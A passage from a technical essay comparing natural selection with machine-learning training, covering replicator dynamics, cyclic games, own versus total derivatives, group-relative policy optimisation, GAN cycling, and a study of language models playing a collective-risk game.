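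But payoffs with no special structure can pass only by coincidence. They must satisfy one equation when there are three variants, three independent equations when there are four, and 36 when there are ten. With three or more variants, a payoff matrix filled with random numbers from a continuous range has zero probability of passing. A hill-climbing model of a mixed population is therefore justified only if there is a reason, such as a common payoff or a common rating, for the payoffs to satisfy these equations.

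### Rock–paper–scissors

In rock–paper–scissors, if a win earns 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, each move outearns the one it beats by 2. The three margins add up to 6 rather than 0, so the game has no potential.

Suppose 60 per cent of the population plays rock, 20 per cent plays paper and 20 per cent plays scissors. Paper earns 0.4, rock earns 0 and scissors earn −0.4, so paper spreads. Scissors then do better as paper becomes common, and rock recovers as scissors become common. Hofbauer and Sigmund state that with payoffs like these the population follows a closed loop around the equal mix. The product of the three shares stays constant at 0.024 along the loop, which implies that each variant's share swings between about 13 and 60 per cent indefinitely.

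No function of the shares can rise throughout such a loop, because the population returns to its starting point. The mean payoff stays at zero, since every gain is another player's loss. At each moment, some variant is spreading because it has an advantage, but these advantages do not add up to lasting change.

The loop stays closed only if a win raises a variant's payoff by as much as a loss lowers it. If the win has the larger effect, the population spirals in to equal shares. If the loss does, it spirals outwards, with each variant in turn making up nearly the whole population. Sigmund reports that populations with separate generations also spiral outwards in zero-sum games like this one, even though the same payoffs give closed loops in continuous time.

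Selection can always increase a function without following its slope. In the inward spiral, the product of the shares always rises, but the population circles the peak as it climbs, so the product's slope does not give the direction of travel. A potential meets a stronger condition, because its slopes alone determine where the population goes next.

*A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) shows that when players each adjust their own mix of strategies by the replicator equation, each moves in the direction that increases its own payoff most steeply, again as measured by the Shahshahani metric. But the other players' moves keep changing how a player's payoff depends on its own mix, and the players' combined changes need not increase any common function.

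With three variants and pairwise encounters, selection produces little more complicated than closed loops and spirals. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that with four variants, a population can settle into a lasting cycle and return to it after a disturbance, and that simulations also show chaos.

### Shared payoffs and transfers

Splitting the payoff matrix into two parts separates what matters for the mean from what matters for selection. The *symmetric part* gives both players in an encounter the average of their two payoffs. The *antisymmetric part* is the transfer between them that turns these equal payoffs into the actual ones. When a cooperator meets a defector in the donation game, the cooperator earns −1 and the defector earns 3. The symmetric part gives each of them 1, and the antisymmetric part moves 2 from the cooperator to the defector.

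Bratus and colleagues start by observing that the mean depends only on the symmetric part of the payoff matrix, because the transfers in the antisymmetric part cancel across the population. Selection responds to both parts, since a variant spreads just as well on payoff taken from others as on payoff it helps to create. A partnership game has no transfers, while the standard rock–paper–scissors game consists entirely of them, so its variants' shares keep changing while the mean stays constant.

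Let Bᵢ be variant i's average payoff from the symmetric part and Cᵢ its average from transfers. The replicator equation then gives

dM/dt = 2[Var(B) + Cov(B, C)],

with the variance and covariance weighted by shares. The mean falls when variants that gain from transfers do badly enough on the symmetric part. In the donation game at x = 0.9, the variance is 0.09 and the covariance is −0.18, so the mean falls at a rate of 0.18, which agrees with the earlier calculation. The 2026 chapter on the geometry of the fitness surface, also by Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina, makes the same decomposition but prints a minus sign before the cross term. That must be a slip, because it would make the mean rise in this example.

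The split also helps to explain where a population comes to rest. Suppose that all the variants earn the same payoff at some mix, so selection does not change their shares. Bratus and colleagues show that this mix is stable if the surface of mean payoff curves downwards in every direction. Transfers do not affect this test because they do not change the mean, but they do change each variant's payoff and so help to determine which mix makes the payoffs equal. The population can therefore settle away from the highest mean payoff, even when the surface is smooth and has only one peak.

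The 2026 chapter also proves a condition for the two points to coincide. At a mix where all the variants are present and earn the same, the mean has zero slope in every direction if and only if each variant's transfers sum to zero. Matrices in which each row is the row above shifted by one place always meet this condition when the variants have equal shares. If the zero-slope point is also a strict peak, it is the highest point overall, and selection leads there from any mix that contains every variant.

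The chapter and the earlier paper by Bratus and colleagues both make the stronger claim that a mix which resists invasion by any small group of newcomers must be a local peak of the mean. Hawk–dove is a counterexample, because its final mix of half hawks and half doves resists invasion, but the mean would be higher with slightly fewer hawks. The proof shows only that the surface curves downwards, which can also happen partway down a slope. The claim is correct for partnership games.

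### The hypercycle

The hypercycle is a ring of variants in which each one helps the next multiply. Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster studied it as a model of molecules that copied themselves before there were cells. Molecules that replicate independently at fixed rates compete until only the fastest remains, and the information in the others is lost. In a ring, each kind depends on its predecessor, so all the kinds can persist.

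Take three variants. Variant 1 earns 0.25 from meeting variant 3, variant 2 earns 0.30 from meeting variant 1, and variant 3 earns 0.35 from meeting variant 2. All other meetings earn nothing. The structure is that of rock–paper–scissors with unequal prizes and no penalty for losing. It fails the triangle condition, since the margins add up to 0.9. Bratus and colleagues calculate both the stable mix and the mix with the highest mean. Their shares give the following means:

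| Mix | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | 26.9% | 38.5% | 34.6% | 0.101 |
| Stable mix | 32.7% | 28.0% | 39.3% | 0.098 |

If the population started at the best mix, selection would move it away. Variant 3 would score about 0.135 there, well above the mean, while variants 1 and 2 would score only 0.087 and 0.081. Variant 3 would spread at their expense, and the mean would fall.

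Variant 2 gives the most valuable help, 0.35 per meeting. It is the most common variant in the best mix and the least common in the stable mix. Payoffs are equal only when each variant's share is inversely proportional to the help it gives, because a variant that gives more help can be rarer and still keep the next variant's payoff at the average. Variant 2's own payoff depends on how common variant 1 is, so helping variant 3 does not directly help variant 2 spread.

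In this example, the stable mean is only about 3 per cent below the highest mean. The gap grows as the rates become more unequal. With rates of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the stable mean is 0.092 and the highest is 0.104, a gap of 11 to 12 per cent. If the three rates are equal, the gap disappears and selection reaches the mix with the highest mean, even though there is still no potential.

Sigmund reports that the mix with equal payoffs is stable in hypercycles of up to four variants but unstable in those of five or more. In these longer hypercycles, no variant dies out, but simulations show lasting cycles in the variants' shares.

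The 2026 chapter gives a four-variant example in which a small change in the payoffs has the same effect. Each variant earns 1 from meeting the one before it in the ring and loses μ from meeting the one opposite. If μ is slightly negative, so that meeting the opposite variant brings a small gain, the population settles at equal shares, where the mean is highest. If μ is slightly positive, equal shares become unstable and the population enters a lasting cycle. Averaged over a cycle, the mean payoff is (1 − μ)/4, or 0.225 when μ is 0.1. An even split between two neighbouring variants would have a mean of 0.25, but selection would not maintain it. One of the two earns 1 from meeting the other, which earns nothing from the meeting, so the first would take over and the mean would fall to zero.

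## Where the comparison with gradient descent holds and fails

Most neural networks learn by *gradient descent*. A loss function measures the network's errors, and each training step changes all the network's parameters slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Gradient ascent is the same procedure used to raise a score. Machine-learning researchers often compare natural selection to gradient ascent, since selection also works by small steps without looking ahead. The comparison gives the correct average direction of change if payoffs are fixed, but the wrong direction in the donation game.

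### Small mutations on a fixed landscape

Suppose a genome is a list of real numbers, like a network's parameters, and a fixed function gives every genome a score. A parent divides into an exact copy and a slightly different mutant. One of the two becomes the ancestor of all later generations, and the mutant's chance of being that ancestor rises with its score advantage over the copy.

In a simple example, a genome consists of two numbers, and its score rises by 2 per unit of the first and by 1 per unit of the second. A mutation moves one of the numbers up or down by 0.1, and the mutant wins with probability one half plus a quarter of its score advantage.

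| Mutation | Change in score | Chance that the mutant wins |
|---|---|---|
| First number up | +0.2 | 55% |
| First number down | −0.2 | 45% |
| Second number up | +0.1 | 52.5% |
| Second number down | −0.1 | 47.5% |

If the four mutations are equally likely, the average change per trial is 0.0025 in the first number and 0.00125 in the second. This 2 to 1 ratio matches the ratio of the slopes, so the average step points along the gradient, although single steps do not and nearly half the winning mutations go downhill. The average step follows the gradient because every mutation has an equally likely opposite, and the uphill one of the pair wins more often. When mutations can go in any direction, the sideways parts of the steps also cancel, because each mutation that points to one side of the steepest route has a mirror image that points equally far to the other side and gains just as much.

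The derivation needs six assumptions, and real evolution breaks all of them to some degree.

| Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Each genome's score is fixed | The landscape changes as the population does, which may then cycle or settle on a mixture |
| Genomes are continuous and of fixed length | DNA changes in jumps, so there are differences between neighbouring genomes but no exact slope |
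| Mutations are equally likely in every direction | The average step leans towards the mutations that arise most often |
| Mutations are vanishingly small | Selection compares scores a finite distance apart, which only approximates the slope |
| Only one lineage exists at a time | Several mutants compete at once, so the population has no single position |
| Lineages do not exchange genes | Offspring combine changes from different ancestors |

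The two assumptions about lineages are the easiest to relax. A large population behaves like a single lineage if each mutation either takes over or disappears before the next one arises. If mutations arise faster than that, exchanging genes helps preserve the comparison. When genes mix freely and every effect is tiny, each mutation succeeds or fails according to its own effect, whatever else is spreading, and the sum of the successful ones still follows the gradient on average. This reasoning requires fixed scores, because without them a mutation can persist at an intermediate share indefinitely, as the tendency to produce sons or daughters does in Fisher's sex-ratio model.

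### How close the match is

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues derive a similar result for neural networks in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020). Their procedure adds random noise of standard deviation σ to every parameter and keeps the change if the loss does not rise. If the loss rises by ΔU, the procedure keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU), so a larger β makes acceptance less likely. For small mutations, the average over many runs is gradient descent, where each step is the downhill slope multiplied by a learning rate of βσ²/2.

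Under the strictest test, which rejects every change that raises the loss, the average step still points straight downhill. Its length is σ/√(2π), about 0.4σ, however steep the slope is. Ordinary gradient descent takes longer steps on steeper slopes, so the match in step size depends on the acceptance rule. Whitelam and colleagues also found the correspondence in simulations with mutations of finite size, in both shallow and deep networks. They needed only one copy of the network rather than a population. More complicated schemes, such as those with several interacting networks, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

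One objection to calling the two processes equivalent is that their noise differs. *Stochastic* gradient descent, the usual training method, estimates the slope at each step from a small random batch of examples. Suppose the true slope is zero for two parameters, but each example pushes either both up or both down. The estimates then move the two parameters together. Under mutation and selection, the two are as likely to move in opposite directions as together, because neither change affects the score.

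Real environments vary, much as batches do, which lends the comparison some support. If half the seasons favour raising both numbers and half favour lowering both, selection also moves them together. But the basic derivation does not include this variation, and adding it does not show that the noise is the same in general. The difference in noise matters for predicting which of several equally good solutions a process will find, but less for predicting the average direction.

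The noise also differs greatly in size. Whitelam and colleagues' formulas imply that, under the strictest acceptance test, a network with a million parameters moves a typical distance of about 700σ per trial, but its average progress down the slope is only 0.4σ.

Another objection is that the model has only one descendant per step, which either replaces its parent or fails to. In biological selection, some individuals leave more offspring than average. Treating each step as a mutation's spread through a whole population answers this objection, because the probability of winning then represents the probability that the mutation takes over.

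A broader criticism is that the result was almost inevitable. If a method tries small random changes and favours no direction in advance, only the slope of the score can distinguish one direction from another. The derivation therefore supports the modest claim that small mutations on a fixed landscape move a lineage uphill on average. It does not justify assuming that evolution shares the finer properties of a particular training method, such as its speed or its choice among solutions.

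### The natural gradient

The comparison can also start from a population that already contains many variants and produces no new ones, so that only their shares change. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (Otwinowski and LaMont, 2019) shows that the replicator equation then follows the *natural gradient* of mean payoff, which measures a step by how much it changes a probability distribution. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) identifies this measure of distance, the Fisher information metric, with Shahshahani's, so this is the earlier result about steepest ascent, stated in the language of machine learning.

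For traits with a bell-shaped distribution, Otwinowski and LaMont give the rate at which the population's average changes as the slope of mean payoff multiplied by the population's variance. If the slope is the same for two independent traits but one has four times the variance, its average changes four times as fast. Selection stops once it has used up this variance, whereas gradient descent can compute a slope from a single network.

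The result assumes that each variant's payoff doesn't depend on time or on the variants' shares of the population. If payoffs do depend on the shares, selection still responds only to each variant's own payoff, so in general it no longer follows the gradient of the mean payoff.

### Own derivative and total derivative

The donation game shows this most clearly if a policy can cooperate with any probability between 0 and 1. Let y be a policy's own probability of cooperating and x that of its partners. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, its payoff is

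J(y, x) = 3x − y.

The *own derivative* is the slope of J in y with x held fixed. It is −1, because a policy that cooperates more gives up 1 per unit and gets nothing in return. In a population where everyone cooperates with probability x, the mean payoff is J(x, x) = 2x. The *total derivative* is the slope of J(x, x) in x. It is +2, the sum of the own derivative, −1, and the 3 per unit that each member gains when its partners cooperate more.

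Start at x = 0.5 with a step size of 0.1.

| | Following the own derivative | Following the total derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | −1 | +2 |
| Mean payoff before the step | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| New probability of cooperating | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Mean payoff after the step | 0.8 | 1.4 |

After five steps along the own derivative, nobody cooperates and the mean is 0, whereas three steps along the total derivative lead to full cooperation and a mean of 2.

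Selection follows the own derivative, the derivative of J(y, x) with respect to y. When a mutant that cooperates with probability y is rare, both it and the residents, which cooperate with probability x, meet almost only residents. The mutant's advantage is therefore J(y, x) − J(x, x), or x − y, so mutants that cooperate less tend to win. The derivation for small mutations applies to each such contest, with J(y, x) as the score and x held fixed. But once a less cooperative mutant takes over, its y becomes the new x, and every genome's score falls.

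Two independent learners also move towards defection if each adjusts its own probability of cooperating by gradient ascent on its own payoff, because each treats the other's behaviour as part of its environment.

The two derivatives conflict only when a policy's effect on others is opposite in sign to its effect on itself, and larger in magnitude. They are equal if the policy's behaviour does not affect its partners, and in a partnership game the total derivative is twice the own derivative.

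### What each seat gets credit for

A training program could use one network for both players, so that the same parameter sets both probabilities. Changing the parameter then changes both players at once, but whether the program follows the total derivative depends on how it assigns credit.

Policy-gradient methods let the policy act at random, then make each action more or less likely according to the return that came with it. They multiply the return by a *score*, the slope of the log-probability of the action taken. For a policy that cooperates with probability x, the score is 1/x for cooperating and −1/(1 − x) for defecting. At x = 0.5, the scores are +2 and −2, and the four possible outcomes are equally likely. The table tracks the player in the first seat.

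| First seat | Second seat | First seat's return | Team return | Score | Own return × score | Team return × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 4 | +2 | +4 | +8 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −1 | 2 | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 3 | 2 | −2 | −6 | −4 |
| Defects | Defects | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | | | **−1** | **+2** |

Weighting each seat's action by that seat's own return gives the own derivative, while crediting both seats with the team's return gives the total derivative. Summing over the two seats doubles both derivatives, which changes only the step size. So a program that trains a single shared network on each seat's own return still trains it to defect, and the average return falls.

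### A benefit that everyone shares

A related question is whether training can favour behaviour whose benefit comes only later. Suppose a model labels a sequence of examples, learning after each one, and a larger value of one of its parameters makes later examples easier. Gradient descent on the current example's loss does nothing to increase that parameter, because it computes the slope before the benefit arrives. Selection among a population of models might seem more likely to favour such behaviour, because the later effects have time to influence which models survive.

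The benefits do show up, but equally in every model. Suppose 10 models in 100 have the helpful value, and all 100 label 60 per cent of examples correctly. The 10 make the next examples easier for every model, and all 100 now label 70 per cent correctly. The 10 have no advantage over the other 90, so the helpful value does not spread. Its own derivative is zero, although its total derivative is positive. If the value also slightly lowered the accuracy of the models that have it, selection would remove it, as in the donation game.

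The argument depends on the models sharing their future examples. If the parameter made later examples easier only for the model that had it, models with the parameter would do better than the rest and spread, but the benefit would still have no effect on gradient descent on the current loss.

### Subtracting a group average

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models, looks much like selection on relative fitness. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. Responses above the average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. Half of a group can therefore be penalised even if every response in it is better than those the model produced earlier in training.

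By itself, this subtraction is harmless. If a response to a maths problem earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its reward does not depend on the other responses. Their rewards are unrelated to the response, and since the score averages zero, subtracting them does not change the average step. The group's average includes the response's own reward, however, which makes the average step slightly shorter. Programmers subtract the average because it makes the steps less erratic. The replicator equation also subtracts the mean payoff, and with fixed payoffs the mean still rises.

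The trouble starts when a response's reward depends on the rest of its group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that the average training step then follows

own effect + α × effect on the others' rewards,

where the own effect is a response's influence on its own reward. Training on the group's total reward gives α = 1, which is the total derivative. Training on each response's own reward, with no group average, gives α = 0. GRPO gives α = −1/(K − 1), where K is the number of responses in a group, so it penalises a response for raising the rewards of the others.

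In the donation game, cooperating changes a player's own payoff by −1 and its partner's by +3. With K = 2, the formula gives −1 − 3 = −4, a stronger push towards defection than the −1 from the derivative of the player's own payoff. Defecting improves a player's relative standing because it raises the player's payoff by 1 and lowers the partner's by 3. If the benefit of 3 is split among more groupmates, the result is −2 for groups of four and about −1.4 for groups of eight. It approaches −1 as groups grow but never becomes positive.

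Rewards of this kind are common in work on diversity, where developers give a response a bonus for differing from others in its group so that the model learns to vary its answers. Gao and colleagues show that in groups of two, such a bonus has no effect under GRPO if both responses receive the same amount, because it cancels when they are compared. The bonus keeps a third of its proper weight in groups of four and three sevenths in groups of eight. Developers can compensate by enlarging the bonus in groups of four or eight, but not in groups of two.

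One test of the theory used Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model, which had to answer survey questions in the same proportions as the people of a given country. The reward favoured popular answers and penalised a response for matching others in its group, so the best policy was to reproduce the real spread of opinion. With groups of two, the penalty cancelled out and only popularity counted.

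| Training method, groups of two | Squared error against the human answers |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.197 |
| GRPO | 0.491 |
| Own reward, no group average | 0.131 |
| Total reward of the group | 0.081 |

GRPO pushed the model towards the majority answer and left it further from human opinion than before training. Larger groups reduced the error, but with eight responses per group it was still 0.179, compared with 0.077 for training on the group's total.

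In a second experiment, the model answered open-ended prompts and received a higher reward for answers that were good and different. GRPO with groups of two reduced the number of distinct answers in ten samples from 4.33 to 2.65, while the quality of the first answer rose from 7.58 to 9.04. A developer who checked only one answer per prompt would have seen the improvement in quality but not the loss of variety. When asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, the model answered 23 in seven of ten samples.

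The experiments used only one model, and the method that performed best was Gao and colleagues' own. But the formula is exact, and the trained models ended close to its predictions. GRPO can also do well with some rewards that depend on the group. It reached the best possible result when the model had to produce at least one correct answer and the correct responses split the credit.

Some methods make the reward itself a comparison. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) scores long written answers by how they fare against other answers to the same query. Because the opponents change as the model does, it measures performance on separate tests rather than treating the training reward curve as a sign of convergence. If the reward is a win rate within the group, its average is constant, so training can change the model a great deal without moving that average.

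### Gradient steps that circle

In the donation game, learners who each follow the derivative of their own payoff climb a function, though not the mean payoff, while in other games they don't climb any function. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) brought this problem to the attention of people who train several networks against each other, and *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) extended the analysis. The researchers' main practical concern was generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones.

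In a simple example, one player chooses x to minimize xy, and the other chooses y to maximize it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither can gain by moving alone. If both follow their own gradients simultaneously, x falls at rate y while y rises at rate x. The squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², stays constant, so the pair moves in a circle around the equilibrium.

A computer takes steps of finite size, which move the values away from the equilibrium. With step size η, the new values are x − ηy and y + ηx. Their squares add up to (1 + η²)(x² + y²), so each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η². The distance always grows because each step runs at a right angle to the line from the equilibrium. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, compare this with two other ways of taking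 the steps. If the squared distance starts at 1 and η is 0.1, their formulas give the following results.

| Method | Squared distance after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Both players move at once | About 21,000 |
| Players take turns | Between 0.95 and 1.05 |
| Both look one step ahead before moving | About 0.00005 |

A smaller step slows the outward drift but cannot stop it. If the players take turns instead of moving simultaneously, they keep circling the equilibrium, but the average of all their positions so far approaches it. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) notes that people who train GANs mostly use alternating steps, although theorists had mostly studied simultaneous ones. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) derives a convergence rate for alternating steps, with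 an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

Balduzzi and colleagues trace the circling to how each player's slope responds to the other's move. The two responses are equal in a potential game, where the players jointly climb a single function, and equal and opposite in the xy game, which produces pure rotation. Most games mix the two, and for these they propose a correction, *symplectic gradient adjustment*, that uses the rotating part to turn the players inwards. In a test by Letcher and colleagues, a GAN that had to reproduce 16 clusters of points failed completely with ordinary simultaneous steps but converged quickly with the adjusted ones.

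The correction would do nothing in the donation game. Each learner's slope is −1 whatever the other does, so there is no rotation to remove, and the learners go straight to mutual defection. Stabilizing training therefore does not necessarily raise the average.

Selection can rotate in the same way. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) cites the mathematician Josef Hofbauer's proof that when two populations play against each other under the replicator equation, some quantity stays constant, as energy does in mechanics. This does not always produce a cycle. In the donation game, the difference between the two populations' log-odds of cooperation stays constant while cooperation disappears from both.

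Current research is mostly about when gradient methods converge. *On the Geometry of Games and their Solvers* (2026) lists them as converging in potential games and cycling where a game has rotating components. *PDO-Split* (2026) uses the slopes near the players' current position to measure how far the potential part outweighs the competitive part, without having to find the potential itself. For a class of games in continuous time, *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) proves that players who each follow their own gradient converge to a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing its behaviour alone. In the donation game, everybody defects at the only Nash equilibrium, so a method guaranteed to reach it would end at the lowest mean payoff the game allows.

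## Group size and selection between groups

In the donation game, a cooperator would earn more by defecting, and defection spreads. In larger groups, selection can even eliminate an act that raises the actor's own payoff. Whether it does depends on how many other members the act affects and on the size of the population within which selection acts on differences in payoff.

### Comparison inside one group

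A linear public good extends the donation game to groups. Each of n members either contributes one unit or keeps it. The game multiplies the contributions by r and divides the result equally among all n members, including those who gave nothing. A contributor gets r/n back from its own unit, so contributing raises its payoff whenever r exceeds n.

If the whole population is one group with n = 6 and r = 12, and three members contribute 1 each, the pot is 36 and everyone receives 6. After subtracting their contributions, the contributors end with 5 and the others with 6. A contributor that stopped would end with only 4, because the pot would shrink to 24. But selection depends on how members' payoffs compare with each other, not on what a contributor would earn by stopping, and the members who gave nothing are ahead by 1. Raising r does not close this gap, since everyone gets the same share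 of the pot. Contributors therefore disappear, and the mean payoff falls from 5.5 to 0. It would have been 11 if everyone had contributed.

Now let the population have N members, k of whom contribute, and let groups of n form at random. A contributor's groupmates come from N − 1 others, of whom k − 1 contribute. For a member that keeps its unit, k of the N − 1 others contribute. It therefore has slightly more contributors among its groupmates, (n − 1)/(N − 1) more on average, and each of them is worth r/n to it. A contributor's overall advantage is

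r/n − 1 − (r/n)(n − 1)/(N − 1) = (r/n)(N − n)/(N − 1) − 1.

Selection favours contributing only if this is positive, which requires

r > n(N − 1)/(N − n).

| Population size | Multiplier needed in groups of six |
|---|---|
| 6 | No multiplier is enough |
| 7 | 36 |
| 8 | 21 |
| 12 | 11 |
| 30 | 7.25 |
| 100 | 6.32 |
| Very large | 6 |

In a very large population, selection favors contributing once the multiplier r is high enough for a contribution to raise the contributor's own payoff. The threshold is higher in a smaller population because the members who benefit from a contribution make up a larger share of the contributor's competitors. Contributions raise the mean payoff whenever r exceeds 1, so in a population of 30, selection lowers the mean for any r between 1 and 7.25.

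A contributor's advantage equals the effect of contributing on its own payoff minus the average effect on each of the other N − 1 members. Gao and colleagues' formula for GRPO has the same form, with a group of responses in place of the population. This rule also explains why the helpful value did not spread among the 100 models in the earlier example.

The same comparison can favour an act that hurts the member that performs it. In an isolated group of six, a member that gives up 1 to make each of the others lose 2 ends up 1 ahead of them. In a population of 30, those losses average only 0.34 across the other 29 members, less than the 1 it gave up, so the act no longer spreads.

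### Five language models at one table

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, studied these effects with five commercial language models. In their collective-risk game, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p. An equal split of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. The group does best by meeting the target exactly when p is above one half and by paying nothing when p is below one half.

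Two players in the same group share the pool and the risk, so the one who contributes less has the higher expected payoff whether or not the group meets its target, unless missing the target makes catastrophe certain.

The models' contributions barely changed with the level of risk. When six copies of one model played together, almost every copy of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed 2 units in every round, and its groups always reached the target. Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed slightly more than its share and nearly always reached the target, while GPT-5.6 Luna reached it in 70 per cent of games. Grok 4.20 always reached the target but kept contributing long afterwards. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the last, and its groups reached the target in only 2 per cent of games.

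The next table gives the average expected payoffs when Qwen and Gemini shared a table at a risk of 0.9.

| Qwen's seats out of six | Qwen's payoff per seat | Gemini's payoff per seat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20.00 |
| 1 | 9.52 | 9.16 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 3.81 |
| 4 | 2.17 | 2.01 |
| 5 | 2.18 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 2.15 | – |

A single Qwen agent grouped with five Gemini agents earns less than half of what a Gemini agent would have earned in its place, because the substitution usually leaves the group one payment short of the target. But the Qwen agent loses slightly less than the Gemini agents do, so it has the highest payoff in the group.

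Huynh and colleagues then calculated which model would prevail if agents imitated those with higher payoffs, using the measured payoffs and the same random sampling of groups as in the derivation above. In this calculation, new models enter rarely, so the population almost always consists of a single model. The calculation gives the fraction of time that each model would make up the population. They weighted each model's success rate when playing with copies of itself by that fraction. The results are therefore predictions from measured games rather than observations of an evolving population.

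At a risk of 0.9, a population of one table would reach the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent for a model picked at random. The outcome depends on β, which measures how strongly payoff differences affect imitation.

| Population at risk 0.9 | β | Qwen's fraction of time | Gemini's fraction of time | Target reached | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model picked at random | – | 20% | 20% | 76% | 12.0 |
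| One table of 6 | 0.1 | 27% | 29% | 67% | 13.9 |
| One table of 6 | 1 | 47% | 23% | 47% | 10.6 |
| One table of 6 | 10 | 99% | 0% | 1% | 2.2 |
| 30 agents | 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 20.0 |

Weak selection raises the mean payoff above that of a random choice, mainly because it removes Grok, which overpays. Stronger selection then favours Qwen, and the mean payoff falls sharply. At β = 1, the target rate clearly falls, but it is unclear whether the mean payoff does, because when Huynh and colleagues resampled their games, the payoff of the one-table population ranged from 8.8 to 13.0, which includes the 12.0 of a random choice.

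At a risk of 0.1, selection within one table cuts the target rate from 76 to 9 per cent but raises the mean payoff from 17.0 to 19.5, because the target is not worth reaching when catastrophe is unlikely. The population therefore does worse if the objective is to meet targets, but better if it is to keep money.

The winner changes with population size because a Gemini agent is grouped with Qwen less often in a larger population. In a population of 30 with one Qwen agent and 29 Gemini agents, Qwen is always grouped with five Gemini agents and earns 9.52. A Gemini agent is grouped with Qwen only 5 times in 29 and otherwise earns 20, so its average is about 18.1. With seven agents, a Gemini agent is grouped with Qwen five times in six, but earning 20 the rest of the time still raises its average to about 11.0, above Qwen's 9.52. In the full calculation, Gemini becomes the winner at seven agents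 when the risk is 0.9 and at eight when it is 0.5. When the risk is 0.1, Qwen wins at every population size tested.

The finding comes from only five models playing one game, with prompts in English and each mixture played ten times. The models sat in fixed blocks of seats, so their positions might have affected the results. Changing the population size changes not only the comparison of payoffs but also the mix of players at each table and the path by which a model takes over. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and limit their claims to these models in this setting.

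The results also depend heavily on Qwen being available and playing as it did. Without Qwen, GPT-5.6 Luna wins in a population of one table. At a risk of 0.5, selection then raises the mean payoff to 18.5, compared with about 15.5 for a random choice among the remaining four. When Huynh and colleagues deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen's average payment rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units. The tendency to skip the last payment therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a developer who changed the wording could change which model selection favours.

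### Splitting selection into two levels

When a population contains several groups, a variant can lose ground inside every group and still become more common overall. The Price equation applies to groups as well as to individuals, and it separates the two effects. Let z_g be the average trait of a group and w_g the group's average payoff divided by the population's mean payoff. For groups of equal size, the change in the population's average trait is

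Δz̄ = Cov(w_g, z_g) + Ave(w_g Δz_g).

The covariance now measures selection between groups, and the second term is the average change within groups, weighted by how many offspring each group leaves.

Suppose two groups have ten members each. The first has nine cooperators and one defector, and the second has one cooperator and nine defectors. If x is the share of cooperators in a group, each defector in that group leaves 2 + 3x offspring and each cooperator leaves 1 + 3x.

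| | Mostly cooperators | Mostly defectors | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 9 of 10 (90%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 3.7 | 1.3 | 3.46 |
| Offspring per defector | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.54 |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 33.3 of 38 (87.6%) | 1.3 of 22 (5.9%) | 34.6 of 60 (57.7%) |

Defectors have one more offspring than cooperators in both groups, so the share of cooperators falls in both. But the mostly cooperative group leaves 38 offspring and the other only 22, so the overall share of cooperators rises from 50 to 57.7 per cent. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Selection between groups adds 10.7 percentage points to the overall share, and selection within them subtracts 3.0. The mean number of offspring rises from 3.0 to about 3.15 in the next generation.

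Cooperators leave more offspring overall because they tend to live with other cooperators. The average cooperator's group is 82 per cent cooperators, and the average defector's is 18 per cent. Let F be the difference, here 0.64. F is also the fraction of the total variance in cooperation that lies between groups rather than within them. Living among more cooperators is worth 3 × 0.64 = 1.92 offspring, while cooperating costs 1. In general, with a benefit b and a cost c, cooperation spreads when

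bF > c.

When groups form at random, their compositions differ only by chance, and F averages (N − n)/(n(N − 1)). Substituting this into the condition, with b = r and c = 1, gives the earlier threshold for the public good. In a population of one group, there is no variance between groups, so F is zero and no benefit is large enough. In a large population with random groups of ten, F is about 0.1, so the benefit must exceed ten times the cost.

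The two-group example is therefore favourable. Randomly dividing the 20 members would produce a split this uneven only about once in 900 times. Something has to bring cooperators together, such as kinship or a choice of partners.

If the two groups keep growing separately, the overall share of cooperators rises for four generations, to about 70 per cent, and then starts to fall. By then, nearly the whole population descends from the group that was mostly cooperators, so selection between groups has little variance left to act on, while defectors continue to gain within that group. For cooperation to last, new groups must form often enough, and differ enough, to restore the variance between groups.

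### Hens, cages and prompts

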